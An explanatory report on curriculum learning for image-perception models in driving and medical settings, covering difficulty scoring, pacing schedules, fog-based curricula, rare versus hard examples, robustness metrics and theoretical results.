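# Curriculum learning and the robustness of perception models in safety-critical settings

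## What curriculum learning and robustness mean

Curriculum learning trains a machine-learning model on material that gets harder over time according to a schedule. The usual alternative gives the model all the material from the start, in random order. The idea comes from schooling, where pupils learn arithmetic before algebra, and researchers have tried it on text, speech, robots and images. This report covers images, mainly those that driving systems and medical software have to interpret. Researchers hope that a model trained from easy to hard will handle fog, darkness, rare objects and unfamiliar equipment better, and that people will find its failures easier to foresee. When such a model scores better, it is nearly always uncertain whether the order caused the gain or something else that changed along with the order did.

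### How a vision network learns

A vision network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an image as a grid of pixel values and outputs, for example, a probability for each possible label. The network is trained on images paired with the right answers. For each image, a formula called the loss measures, as a single number, how far the output is from the right answer. The training program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss, and moves all the weights a small step in that direction. Each step normally uses a batch of images. A full pass through the training set is called an epoch. With 50,000 images and batches of 100, an epoch takes 500 steps, and training usually lasts many epochs.

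Standard training draws every batch at random from the whole training set. In their survey *Curriculum Learning*, Soviany, Ionescu and colleagues (2021) treat this as the normal practice that curricula are meant to replace. Standard training aims to minimize the average loss, so if night scenes make up 1% of the training images, a network can do badly on them and still reach a low average.

A curriculum changes which images are available at each point in training. It needs a scoring function, which rates the difficulty of each example, and a pacing function, which sets how much of the ranked training set is in use at a given time. An anti-curriculum reverses the ranking, so the hardest examples come first.

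### From Elman to Bengio

The idea goes back at least to Elman's *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993). Elman, a cognitive scientist, trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar full of nested clauses. When the network got the whole language at once, it failed even on its training data. Elman then split the training into five phases of 10,000 sentences each, starting with only simple sentences and raising the share of complex ones by 25 percentage points per phase until all were complex. Trained this way, the network learned the grammar and handled new sentences as well. Another simulation left the sentences unchanged but limited the network's memory, wiping it after every third or fourth word at first and then at longer intervals, and this also worked. So from the beginning, "starting small" could mean changing either the data or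 the learner.

The result proved fragile. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, ran 20 networks per condition on similar grammars and found that the networks learned readily from the full language, and that starting simple was usually a hindrance. Starting simple helped reliably only in a contrived case. Even with settings close to Elman's, starting with the full language worked better. Their explanation was that such networks learn short-range patterns before long-range ones anyway, so the training data need not be ordered to make this happen.

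Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave the method its name and a formal definition. Let P(z) be the distribution of examples z that the model should finally learn from, and let λ run from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. At stage λ the model trains on

Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) P(z),

where the weight W_λ(z) lies between 0 and 1. The sequence counts as a curriculum if the entropy of Q_λ (roughly, the variety of the material) keeps rising and no example's weight ever falls. At λ = 1 every weight is 1, so training ends on the full target data. Oddly, difficulty appears in neither condition. A training set that grew in random order would qualify, and Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, later used exactly that, under the name random curriculum, as a control.

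In a small image experiment by Bengio and colleagues, a network sorted grey images of 32 by 32 pixels into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The network trained on an easy set of only squares, circles and equilateral triangles until a chosen epoch, then switched to the full range of shapes. Over 20 random starts per setting, test error was lowest when the network spent 128 of the permitted 256 epochs on easy shapes. Because the curriculum network had seen two datasets and the baseline only one, Bengio and colleagues also trained a network on both sets mixed together. Its error was significantly higher than the best curriculum's and about the same as that of a curriculum that switched at epoch 16.

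That is decent evidence that the order of training examples matters, but it comes from toy images with an easy set made by hand. *Level Up* (Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) still describes curriculum learning as lacking widespread acceptance.

### Four things that can be put in order

The simplest curriculum keeps the dataset fixed and changes only the order in which the network sees the examples. For instance, a network might train on clear-cut X-rays before ambiguous ones.

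A curriculum can also vary the amount of detail in each image. The model trains on every image from the start, but the images are blurred or at low resolution at first and sharpen as training goes on. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) defines its curriculum as a blur schedule of this kind, and notes that blurred images are harder to classify. "Easy first" is therefore a doubtful description, since the early images contain less information but are more difficult for the model. *SpectralTrain* (2025) applies a related method to hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light. Training begins on a compressed spectrum and gradually restores the bands.

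A curriculum can also order images by the conditions in which they were taken, moving from clear weather through light fog to dense fog, or from day through dusk to night. The later stages often add images that a clear-weather baseline is never trained on.

Finally, a curriculum can vary the difficulty of adversarial training, which alters training images to make the model fail, by starting with weak alterations and making them stronger as training continues.

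Curricula over the data, the model and the task are different interventions that share a name. Soviany and colleagues play down the differences, arguing that all three are equivalent because each smooths the loss early in training. That may be right as a description of the optimisation, but it doesn't help identify where a gain came from. A network trained on foggy images has information about fog that a network trained only on clear ones lacks, whatever order the images came in. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, study only the reordering of a fixed dataset, and class gradually increasing image resolution as a more drastic change to training.

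### Robustness and predictability

A perception model turns sensor data, such as camera images or laser scans, into labels, boxes or maps of a scene. A setting is safety-critical when the model's errors can injure or kill someone. Even with an excellent average score, a car's detector may miss a pedestrian stepping out between parked vans, and a screening model may miss a small tumour, so the patient goes home with an all-clear.

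"Robustness" has at least four meanings in this literature, and a gain in one is no guarantee of a gain in the others.

A model is robust to corruption if it stays accurate when noise, blur, simulated weather or compression degrades the image. The standard test is ImageNet-C, for which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of computer-generated corruption, at five strengths each, to photographs from the ImageNet collection. Corruption tests measure average performance on damage that doesn't depend on the model being tested. Robustness to attack is a stricter standard because it concerns the worst case, in which an attacker looks for the pixel change, within a size limit, that most harms a particular model.

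Robustness to new conditions concerns real changes in scene or equipment. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model trained on one hospital's images that does poorly on another's because the machines differ. The general term is distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. The effects of real shifts are harder to isolate than those of artificial damage. Each image in a corruption benchmark has an undamaged version, so any drop in accuracy comes from the damage, whereas night photographs usually differ from daytime ones in streets and traffic as well as light.

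Robustness on rare cases concerns what an image shows. The image may be sharp and well lit but contain something uncommon, such as a person crossing the road in a wheelchair or an unusual type of tumour.

Predictability, which is how well people can know when a model will fail, is separate from robustness. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list the two separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, using a scheme they drew from aviation, nuclear power and car engineering. They study software agents, but *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) applies the same dimensions to classifiers. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) shows why the separation matters with a hypothetical example of six self-driving systems that all have an average performance of 62.5%. One system's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, another's depends on fog,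 and two others fail in no simple pattern. The fog-sensitive car is not robust to fog, but its operator can keep it off the road on foggy days, while no similar precaution is possible for the two cars without a simple failure pattern.

A model's failures can be predicted from outside the model, for example with a rule based on the weather, or from the model's own confidence. Confidence doesn't help when a detector misses a pedestrian, because the detector draws no box and so gives no confidence score to check.

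### The measures

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on undisturbed test images of the same kind as the training images. A model that gets 940 out of 1,000 right scores 94%.

Mean corruption error (mCE) measures error on corrupted images, and lower is better. In the ImageNet-C version, the tester adds up the model's error rates at the five strengths of one corruption and divides by the total for AlexNet, an older network used as the baseline. If a model's errors in simulated fog are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%, they add up to 200. If AlexNet's add up to 250, the model's fog score is 200/250, or 80%. If its blur score is 90%, the mean over the two is 85%; the real benchmark averages 15 corruptions. Some papers skip the division, so mCEs from different papers may not be comparable. A model that is simply more accurate on all images will also get a better mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich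 report an mCE of 100 for AlexNet and 76.7 for the much newer ResNet-50, but when they counted only the extra errors that corruption caused, they found negligible change between the two.

Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures how well a model performs segmentation, which is assigning a class to every pixel in an image. If a pedestrian covers 100 pixels and the model labels 80 pixels as pedestrian, 60 of them correctly, the overlap is 60 and the combined area is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120. The pedestrian score is therefore 60/120 = 0.5. If road scores 0.9, the mean over the two classes is 0.7. The mean gives both classes equal weight, even though pedestrians fill far fewer pixels than road.

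Average precision is a score for detectors, which draw boxes around objects. The tester ranks the boxes from most to least confident and, at each correct box, calculates the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that were correct. Suppose a test has two pedestrians and the detector draws three boxes, of which the first and third are correct. Precision is 1/1 at the first correct box and 2/3 at the second, so the average over the two pedestrians is about 0.83. If the detector had missed the second pedestrian, that pedestrian would count as zero and the score would drop to 0.5. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth this calculation and in how closely a box must fit an object to count as correct.

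Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group in the test set. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds, with waterbirds on land in only 56 of the 4,795 training images. A model with standard training scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The measure is noisy when groups are small, since one image in a group of 20 changes that group's score by five points.

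Calibration error compares confidence with results. If a model is 70% confident on ten images and gets seven right, it is calibrated at that level; if it gets four right, the gap is 30 points. Expected calibration error sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine images, which fall into three occupied bins:

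| Images in bin | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.545 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.20 |

The weighted average is about 0.104, and a perfect score is 0. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) suggests also looking at the largest gap, which here is 0.20, in the bin where the model was most confident. A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence gives no indication of which answers are wrong. Pavlovic gives the example of a model that scores a perfect 0 by answering "cat" to everything with 70% confidence, on a set that is 70% cats.

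### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Researchers can credit a gain to the order of training only if the runs they compare use the same data, augmentation (the blurring, noise and other alterations applied to training images) and training budget. A fog curriculum needs a baseline that trains on the same foggy images, shuffled in from the first step. A blur schedule needs one that trains on the same mixture of blur levels in random order, and an attack schedule needs one that trains on the same range of attack strengths. When the training set grows over time, a random curriculum, which adds examples on the same schedule but in random order, separates the effect of growth from the effect of ranking the examples.

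Matching training budgets by steps is safer than matching them by epochs, because an early curriculum epoch on a fifth of the data has only a fifth of the steps of a full epoch. If the difficulty scores come from another trained model, that model's training also counts toward the curriculum's budget.

Comparisons also need to account for tuning effort. Wu and colleagues tried 180 pacing functions for each ordering, with three runs each. Comparing the best of 180 with one standard run would have favored the curriculum by giving it 179 extra chances of a good result by luck. So they also made 540 standard runs, averaged them in groups of three, and used the best of those 180 averages as a baseline.

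## How images and driving scenes are ordered by difficulty

Most image curricula, including those Wu and colleagues ran, use a scoring function to sort the training images by difficulty. At training step t, the model trains on batches drawn at random from the first g(t) images in the sorted list, where g is the pacing function.

Sorting images strictly from easy to hard can unbalance the classes early in the order. If cars are easier for a network to recognize than bicycles, the first few thousand images may contain almost no bicycles. Wu and colleagues gave class balance priority over exact order, so their ranking holds within each class but only roughly across the whole set.

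### Scores that come from a model

The simplest difficulty score is the loss of a reference model, a network already trained on the same images. For classification, the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the model's probability for the right label. An image with p = 0.9 scores 0.11 and one with p = 0.2 scores 1.61, so the second counts as harder.

An image's learned epoch is the first epoch from which the model always gets it right. If the model is right in epoch 5, wrong in epoch 6 and right from epoch 7 onwards, the image's learned epoch is 7.

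The consistency score measures how often models classify an image correctly without having trained on it. A researcher trains many models on random subsets that leave the image out, then calculates the share of models that classify it correctly. A high score means the image is easy, so the score must be reversed to measure difficulty. Wu and colleagues also used a related score that needs less compute. They split the training set into quarters, trained on three, recorded the loss on each image in the fourth, and rotated the quarters until every image had a score.

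On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, these scores mostly agreed. The loss of one network after 10 epochs had a rank correlation of 0.84 with published consistency scores, where 1 means an identical order and 0 no relation. After 200 epochs, its correlation with every other score was 0.10 or less. Wu and colleagues suspect that the network had by then memorized its training images, which would push the loss close to zero on all of them and leave little difference to rank them by. So anyone who scores images by loss should stop the reference model early, or score only images it hasn't trained on.

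### Self-paced learning

All of those scores are fixed before the main training run starts. Self-paced learning needs no reference model, because it selects images using the current loss of the model being trained. Wu and colleagues trace the idea to a 2010 paper by Kumar, Packer and Koller, and point out that their own score-and-sort setup can't reproduce it.

In its basic form, the method chooses the network's weights w and a switch vᵢ (0 or 1) for each image i so as to minimize

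Σ vᵢ Lᵢ(w) − τ Σ vᵢ,

where Lᵢ is the loss on image i and τ is a threshold. Switching image i on changes the total by Lᵢ − τ, so it pays exactly when the loss is below τ. The program alternates between setting the switches and training on the images that are on, and it raises τ as it goes. If three images have losses of 0.1, 0.7 and 2.3, a threshold of 0.5 lets in the first and a threshold of 1 lets in the first two. An image can also drop out again if its loss climbs back over the threshold.

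The order now depends on which images are hard for the model at its current stage of training, which a fixed list can't account for. But this creates a feedback loop. The model doesn't train on an image whose loss is above the threshold, so that loss falls only if training on other images lowers it. Otherwise, the model skips the image until the threshold rises above its loss.

### Pacing, with a worked example

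Wu and colleagues describe every pacing function with two parameters. The starting fraction b is the share of the training set in use at the first step, and a is the share of total training time that passes before all the data is in use. They tried six families of curve: logarithmic, exponential, step, linear, quadratic and root. A step function holds the set at its starting size and then lets in everything at once, while the others grow it gradually, some quickly at first and some slowly. With N images and T training steps, the linear version is

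g(t) = N × [b + (1 − b) × t/(aT)], up to a maximum of N.

Setting b = 1 or a = 0 gives standard training. Wu and colleagues also included a = 1.6, for which the full set would be available only after training has ended. With a = 1.6 and b = 0.2, a linear schedule stops at 70% of the data, so the model never trains on the hardest 30%. This schedule doesn't meet the formal definition by Bengio and colleagues, which requires training to reach the full data, but people still call it a curriculum.

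Suppose a team has 10,000 driving images, ranked by the loss of a reference model, and trains for 20,000 steps with batches of 100. It picks b = 0.2 and a = 0.5, so g(t) = 2,000 + 0.8t until step 10,000. The contents of each stage might look like this:

| Step | Images in use | What they might show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The easiest 2,000 | Dry roads in daylight, cars close ahead |
| 5,000 | The easiest 6,000 | Also dusk, light rain, partly hidden pedestrians |
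| 10,000 onwards | All 10,000 | Also night, heavy spray, and anything else the reference model got wrong |

This schedule changes how often the model sees each image, as well as the order. Under standard training, each image would come up about 200 times. Under the curriculum, each of the easiest 2,000 comes up about 300 times, because it shares the early batches with few others, and the hardest image comes up about 100 times. A random curriculum has the same imbalance but spreads it over easy and hard images alike. To separate the effect of order from the effect of repetition, a baseline would have to draw each image as often as the curriculum does, but in shuffled order.

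### Scores for driving scenes

Driving datasets often include information that lets researchers score difficulty without training a model first. Labellers draw a box around each object, which gives its size, and may note how much of it is hidden. A laser scanner gives the object's distance and the number of laser points that landed on it. Small, hidden or distant objects with few points are harder to detect. In medical imaging, the scores can come from experts, such as radiologists who rank cases by how difficult they find them.

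Jia (2025), in *Robust Object Detection for Autonomous Driving via Curriculum-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization*, sorts driving images into easy, medium and hard by combining object size, occlusion and the complexity of the accompanying text description. Jia also describes an automatic score, for which a model that handles both images and text proposes eight boxes for the same object. The more the boxes' overlap with the true box varies, the harder the image is rated. The share of easy images falls linearly to zero at a chosen point in training, which again breaks the formal definition, since no example's weight is supposed to fall. The idea is reasonable, but the reported numbers are hard to trust because Jia credits the same 9.4% gain to one dataset in the introduction and to another in the results.

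Most driving images contain many objects, so the curriculum's designer has to choose how to combine the objects' difficulty scores into one score for the image. If an image shows ten parked cars close by and one half-hidden child 60 metres away, averaging the scores rates the image as easy, while using the hardest object's score rates it as difficult. This choice determines whether the model trains on the child from the start or only near the end.

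It's also unclear whether hand-made scores identify what a model finds difficult. Li, Li and Chen (2026), in *Gradient-Based Data Valuation Improves Curriculum Learning for Game-Theoretic Motion Planning*, scored 5,148 recorded traffic scenarios by averaging six features, including the smallest gap to another road user, the shortest time to a collision and the number of crossing paths. The rank correlation between this score and the model's loss was −0.033, so high-scoring scenarios were no more likely than the rest to give the model trouble. A curriculum that gradually put more weight on the high-scoring scenarios did not significantly outperform uniform training (p = 0.622, with three runs each). The model plans a car's path from recorded positions and doesn't interpret images, so the correlation could well be higher for perception. Still, the scores that agreed closely on CIFAR-10 all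 came from trained networks, so their agreement is little evidence about scores that people design by hand.

### Fog density as a difficulty scale

Fog is unusual in that a single physical number describes how thick it is. Dai, Sakaridis and colleagues (2019), in *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data*, use the standard optical model to add fog to clear photographs. The transmittance, which is the share of light from a point in the scene that gets through to the camera, is

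transmittance = exp(−β × distance),

where β is the density of the fog. Each pixel of the foggy image is a mixture of the clear pixel, weighted by the transmittance, and the whitish colour of the fog, weighted by the remainder. Visibility in metres is 2.996/β, the distance at which transmittance falls to 5%. By definition fog means visibility below 1 kilometre, so β has to be at least about 0.003.

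| β | Visibility | Transmittance at 10 m | At 50 m | At 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | about 600 m | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 0.01 | about 300 m | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 0.02 | about 150 m | 82% | 37% | 2% |

Real photographs aren't labelled with a value of β, so Dai and colleagues trained a network to estimate it, using synthetic images with densities of 0, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. They then used the network to rank 3,808 photographs from foggy drives around Zurich. To check the ranking, they showed people pairs of photographs and asked which was foggier. People's answers matched the ranking for 89.3% of the 10,400 valid pairs. The photographs in each pair were at least 20 percentile points apart in the ranking, so the test left out the closest comparisons. The ranking was the basis for a method that adapts a model to fog in stages.

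Agreement about which image is foggier is relevant to difficulty only if foggier images are harder for a model. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, provide some evidence that they are. They tested two segmentation networks on the same street scenes at the three fog densities in the table. One network's mIoU fell from 75.8% to 73.6% to 68.5%, and the other's from 58.8% to 56.2% to 51.9%. For both, mIoU fell roughly in proportion to β.

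β is a good scale for comparing versions of the same scene but a weaker guide across different scenes, because the effect of fog depends on distance. Transmittance is 82% for a car 10 metres away in the densest fog in the table, but only 37% for a car 200 metres away in the lightest. A photograph of a narrow street in thick fog may well be easier than one of an open motorway in thin fog, even though it would rank as harder by density alone.

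### Hard, rare and mislabelled

An image can have a high loss for different reasons. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022), a study from the self-driving company Waymo, distinguishes hard objects from rare ones. An object is hard if the sensor data is ambiguous, as when a car is far away and mostly hidden. An object is rare if the training set has few others like it, even if it is in plain view. Jiang and colleagues argue that more training data helps with rare objects but does little for hard ones. Wrong labels are a third reason for high loss. Among the rarest objects in Waymo's public dataset, Jiang and colleagues found oversized trucks, flatbed trailers and a motorcycle underneath a trailer, as well as a small number of incorrectly labelled boxes.

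| Property | Example | Would more such examples help? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | A pedestrian 80 metres away with a handful of laser points | Little, if the information isn't in the data |
| Rare | A person crossing in a wheelchair, close and in daylight | Yes |
| Mislabelled | A cyclist whose label is "pedestrian" | No, the label needs correcting |

Jiang and colleagues tested whether rare objects can be separated from hard ones. They trained five detectors that differed only in their random starting weights, and measured how much the five disagreed about each object. Disagreement should be high for both hard and rare objects, so they then removed the probable hard cases, keeping only objects that had more than 200 laser points and were less than 50 metres away. They used vehicles longer than 7 metres as a proxy for rarity. These made up 2.6% of a random selection, 13.7% of the objects with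 the most disagreement, and 24.6% after the filter. A different method, which directly estimates how unusual the detector's internal representation of an object is, reached 30.6%.

That filter suits its purpose of choosing objects worth paying people to label. But it would be a poor guide to which objects matter on the road, because a car at 100 km/h covers 50 metres in under two seconds.

A curriculum based on loss has no such filter. In the worked example, a sharp daylight image of the wheelchair user would rank 9,400th, among the unreadable night scenes and labelling mistakes, because the reference model had hardly any images like it. It would enter training at step 9,250 and be used about 108 times, against 200 under standard training. With a = 1.6 it would never enter. Self-paced learning has the same problem, because the model doesn't train on the image until the threshold rises far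 enough. Leaving out the high-loss tail can be right when the tail is mostly wrong labels, and some of the best schedules in the noisy-label experiments by Wu and colleagues left it out. On a driving dataset, the same schedule would discard rare scenes along with the mistakes.

Reversing the order doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an anti-curriculum starts with all the mislabelled images as well as the one of the wheelchair user. A score based on distance, occlusion and laser points would work much better for this image. The wheelchair user is close and fully visible, so the image would count as easy and be used from the start.

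### Corner cases depend on the training data

Engineers call rare and difficult driving situations corner cases, and have usually defined them by listing examples. Schmidt and colleagues object that such lists ignore what a model has trained on. One earlier scheme counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, though by their account the BMW and Daimler systems that can take over the driving operate only in traffic jams. Their alternative defines a corner case as a new observation x with label y for which

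P(x, y) ≈ 0,

where P is the distribution of the training data. They distinguish two kinds. In a covariate corner case the whole image looks unfamiliar but contains familiar things, such as a foggy street for a model trained only in clear weather. In a semantic corner case the scene looks ordinary but contains an unfamiliar object.

A situation therefore stops being a corner case once the training set covers it. Schmidt and colleagues say this explicitly about weather. A curriculum that adds foggy images can remove a corner case, but one that only reorders a fixed dataset can at most change how well the model learns rare situations already in the data, such as the one with the wheelchair user.

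The definition sets no threshold for how close to zero the probability has to be, so cases such as light fog are borderline. Schmidt and colleagues built a detector for unfamiliar images and measured how often it would rate a random foggy image as stranger than a random clear one, where guessing would give 50%. It did so 68% of the time for light fog (β = 0.005) and 98.5% of the time for denser fog (β = 0.02). They accept that the lightest fog is barely a corner case. A single wheelchair image among 10,000 is also borderline, because the situation appears in the data but a model may still have learned very little about it.

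The definition excludes some dangers. A child who might run out from behind a parked car can be common in the training data and still be a serious risk. Schmidt and colleagues treat this as a question of how the car should behave, for example by slowing down, because no perception model can detect a child hidden from the car's sensors.

### CurricuVLM: scenarios built around failures

Sorting can only use recorded scenes, which include few near-collisions. Researchers who train driving agents in simulation can generate near-collisions. According to *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), early driving curricula ordered scenarios by fixed attributes such as traffic density, and later ones adjust to the agent's performance. *CurricuVLM* (Sheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds new scenarios around the agent's failures.

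CurricuVLM trains a driving policy, not a perception model. The policy takes in the car's speed, the next points on its route and simulated laser readings, and outputs steering, throttle and brake commands. It learns by trial and error, with rewards for progress and penalties for crashes. It never has to label or locate a pedestrian, so CurricuVLM's results are not evidence about perception, but the way CurricuVLM chooses difficulty is instructive.

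When the agent crashes or breaks a safety rule, GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that can interpret images, writes a description of what happened. After a batch of descriptions has built up (20 worked best), GPT-4o looks for a pattern across them and names the area around the car where the agent is weakest: front, behind, left or right. A separate prediction model proposes several plausible paths for each nearby vehicle. The program scores each path by how plausible it is and how likely it is to cause a collision in the weak area, given the agent's recent driving, and uses the highest-scoring path in a new scenario. Only the direction from GPT-4o's several-paragraph analysis enters this score.

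The chance that the next training scenario is one of these dangerous ones is

min(κ × (t/T) × p_max, p_max),

where κ sets how fast it rises and p_max is the ceiling. With κ = 2 and p_max = 0.6, for instance, the chance would be 30% a quarter of the way through training and 60% from halfway on.

Matching training scenarios to the agent's weaknesses seems to work. When Sheng and colleagues switched off the agent's laser readings in one direction, the generated vehicles clustered on that side. In dangerous test scenarios, the agent trained with CurricuVLM crashed 25.1% of the time, compared with 31.5% when the dangerous training scenarios came from a fixed set made in advance and 39.7% when the same learning algorithm was used without the curriculum. In ordinary traffic, the crash rate was 16.0% with CurricuVLM and 18.9% without a curriculum, a much smaller gap, and two rival curriculum methods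 did slightly better than CurricuVLM. The dangerous tests also came from the same generator as the training scenarios, which favours CurricuVLM.

Sheng and colleagues credit the drop from 39.7% to 25.1% to their gradual schedule. But the run without the schedule has the same figures as the plain algorithm, which never trained on generated scenarios, so the comparison removes the dangerous scenarios along with the schedule. A run that mixed them in at a constant rate from the first step would show how much introducing them gradually contributes.

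## What theory predicts about easy-first training

In a mathematical model of training, a researcher can change the order of the examples and hold everything else fixed, which is much harder in a driving simulator. But the mathematical models are less realistic. Most of the theorems below are about models with a single layer of weights. Most also concern how fast a model learns, or how well it does on the kind of data it trained on, rather than how it does when conditions change.

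### Solving a smoothed problem first

A neural network's loss has many local minima, and gradient descent tends to settle in one near its starting point. Bengio and colleagues suggested that a curriculum leads training to a better local minimum, as continuation methods do. These methods replace the loss with a family of functions C_λ(θ), where θ is the network's weights, C₀ is a heavily smoothed version that is easy to minimize, and C₁ is the real loss. They minimize C₀ first, then gradually raise λ while keeping θ at a local minimum of C_λ.

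Here is an example with one weight:

C_λ(θ) = θ² + 10λ(1 − cos 2πθ).

At λ = 1 this function is a bowl covered in ripples, with its lowest minimum at 0 and others near 1, 2, 3 and so on. Gradient descent from θ = 3.2 gets stuck just below 3. If training starts at λ = 0, where there are no ripples, the weight moves to 0 and stays there as λ rises to 1 and the ripples return.

The trick works because the bottom of the smooth bowl lies over the deepest valley. This may not be true in other problems, and Bengio and colleagues say that continuation methods are not guaranteed to find the best solution. They also only hypothesize that curricula work this way, and do not prove that the loss on easy examples is a smoothed version of the loss on all examples. Their evidence is the experiment with shapes, in which both networks trained on the full range of shapes until their validation error stopped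 improving, but ended with different test errors. This suggests that the networks had settled in different valleys.

### Faster convergence in linear regression

Weinshall, Cohen and Amir (2018), in *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning*, proved a result about speed. Their model is linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship by minimizing the squared error, one example at a time. They define an example's difficulty, Ψ², as its loss under the best possible weights, and measure progress as the expected drop in squared distance to those weights in one training step. The theorem is that progress always falls as difficulty rises. (The paper's abstract has the direction backwards.)

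A case with one weight shows why. Suppose the best weight is 0, the current weight is 2, and the input is always 1, so the prediction equals the weight. The target y is +Ψ or −Ψ with equal chance. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the weight to

2 − 0.1 × 2(2 − y) = 1.6 + 0.2y.

The step changes the squared distance from the best weight from 4 to an average of 2.56 + 0.04Ψ², so the expected progress is 1.44 − 0.04Ψ². An example with Ψ = 0 gives 1.44, one with Ψ = 3 gives 1.08, and one with Ψ = 6 gives 0. At a learning rate of 0.01, an example with Ψ = 6 gives 9% less expected progress than one with Ψ = 0, so the advantage of easy examples shrinks when the steps are small.

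The proof assumes that errors above and below the best line are equally likely, and that easy and hard examples have the same distribution of inputs. Difficulty in this theorem therefore means noise in the label, not darkness, distance or rarity. A sharp, correctly labelled photograph of a wheelchair user would count as easy if the best possible model handles it well.

Under the theorem, easier examples also give more expected progress at every step, not just early on. If the current weight is only 0.5 from the best one, expected progress is 0.09 − 0.04Ψ², which falls to zero at Ψ = 1.5. So the result explains why clean examples are useful, but not why training should later move on to hard ones.

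A second theorem shows that, among equally difficult examples and under some further conditions, those with the highest loss under the current weights give the fastest progress. Weinshall and Amir (2018), in *Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions*, extended both results to a standard loss for two-class problems. They use the two results to reconcile curricula with hard example mining, which picks high-loss examples. The useful examples are those with low loss under the final model but high loss under the current one. Self-paced learning, by contrast, picks examples with low current loss.

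The more recent *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives conditions under which a two-stage curriculum reaches the solution in fewer steps. The easier problem has to be better conditioned, which roughly means that its loss curves more evenly in different directions, and its solution has to be closer to the final solution than the starting point is. If the easy stage moves the model away from the final solution, the second stage has to reverse that movement.

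### A steeper objective with the same best solution

Weinshall and colleagues say that their analysis gives no information about final performance. Hacohen and Weinshall (2019) come closer in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, which analyses an average utility, where the utility of an example is e^(−loss). With the usual classification loss, −ln p, the utility is p, the probability of the right label. A curriculum turns the plain average into a weighted one, and the change equals the covariance between the weights and the model's utilities.

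Their ideal curriculum weights each example in proportion to its utility under the best model. If that model's utilities also have the highest covariance with the weights, the curriculum steepens the objective without moving its optimum, meaning that the best model stays the best and its lead over every other model is at least as large as before.

The condition matters, as an example with four images and three candidate models shows:

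| Image | Curriculum weight | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.208 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Plain average | | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Weighted average | | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.77 |

Model A has the highest unweighted average. The curriculum widens A's lead over model B from 0.10 to 0.20, as predicted, but it also moves model C ahead of A. C violates the condition because its utilities have a higher covariance with the weights than A's do. C performs very well on the easy images and very badly on the hardest, so a safety engineer would want to avoid a model like it.

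Networks also normally train on −ln p, not average utility. When p falls from 0.02 to 0.0001, average utility barely changes, but −ln p rises from 3.9 to 9.2. A's average loss is 0.66 and C's is 1.28, so standard training would rank C far behind A.

### Finding a signal in clutter

In *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021) solved a model in which they could calculate how much the order of training examples helps. A fixed "teacher" network labels the data, and a "student" network of the same kind learns the rule. The teacher uses only some of the inputs, half of them in the main analysis, and the student doesn't know which. The irrelevant inputs are zero in easy examples and random noise in hard ones. This is like showing an object on a blank background in easy images and the same object in a cluttered street in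 hard ones.

When the student uses each example once and all settings are tuned, easy-first training beats random order across the range of dataset sizes Saglietti and colleagues examined. It mainly speeds up learning, and the gain in final accuracy is modest. Hard-first training also beats random order in part of the range, and it is the best of the three when the dataset is small and contains few easy examples. Saglietti and colleagues suggest that hard examples may be too noisy to learn much from at any time, so leaving the easy ones until last lets the student make better use of them.

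The benefit disappears or reverses in several cases. When nearly all the inputs are relevant, there is little clutter to identify, so easy-first order doesn't help. When the student starts with large random weights, hard-first training can work better. When the student trains on each stage until it converges, the order of the stages has no lasting effect. The loss in this model is convex, meaning it has a single valley, so the final stage alone determines where the student ends up.

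To give the student a memory of the easy stage, Saglietti and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the weights it had learned there:

(γ/2) × ‖W₂ − W₁‖²,

where W₁ and W₂ are the weights in the two stages and γ sets the strength of the pull. With this penalty the curriculum improved final accuracy, and easy-first training nearly always beat hard-first, which in turn beat training on everything at once. The gain over standard training now comes from the order and the penalty together. Only the comparison with hard-first training, which has the same penalty, isolates the order.

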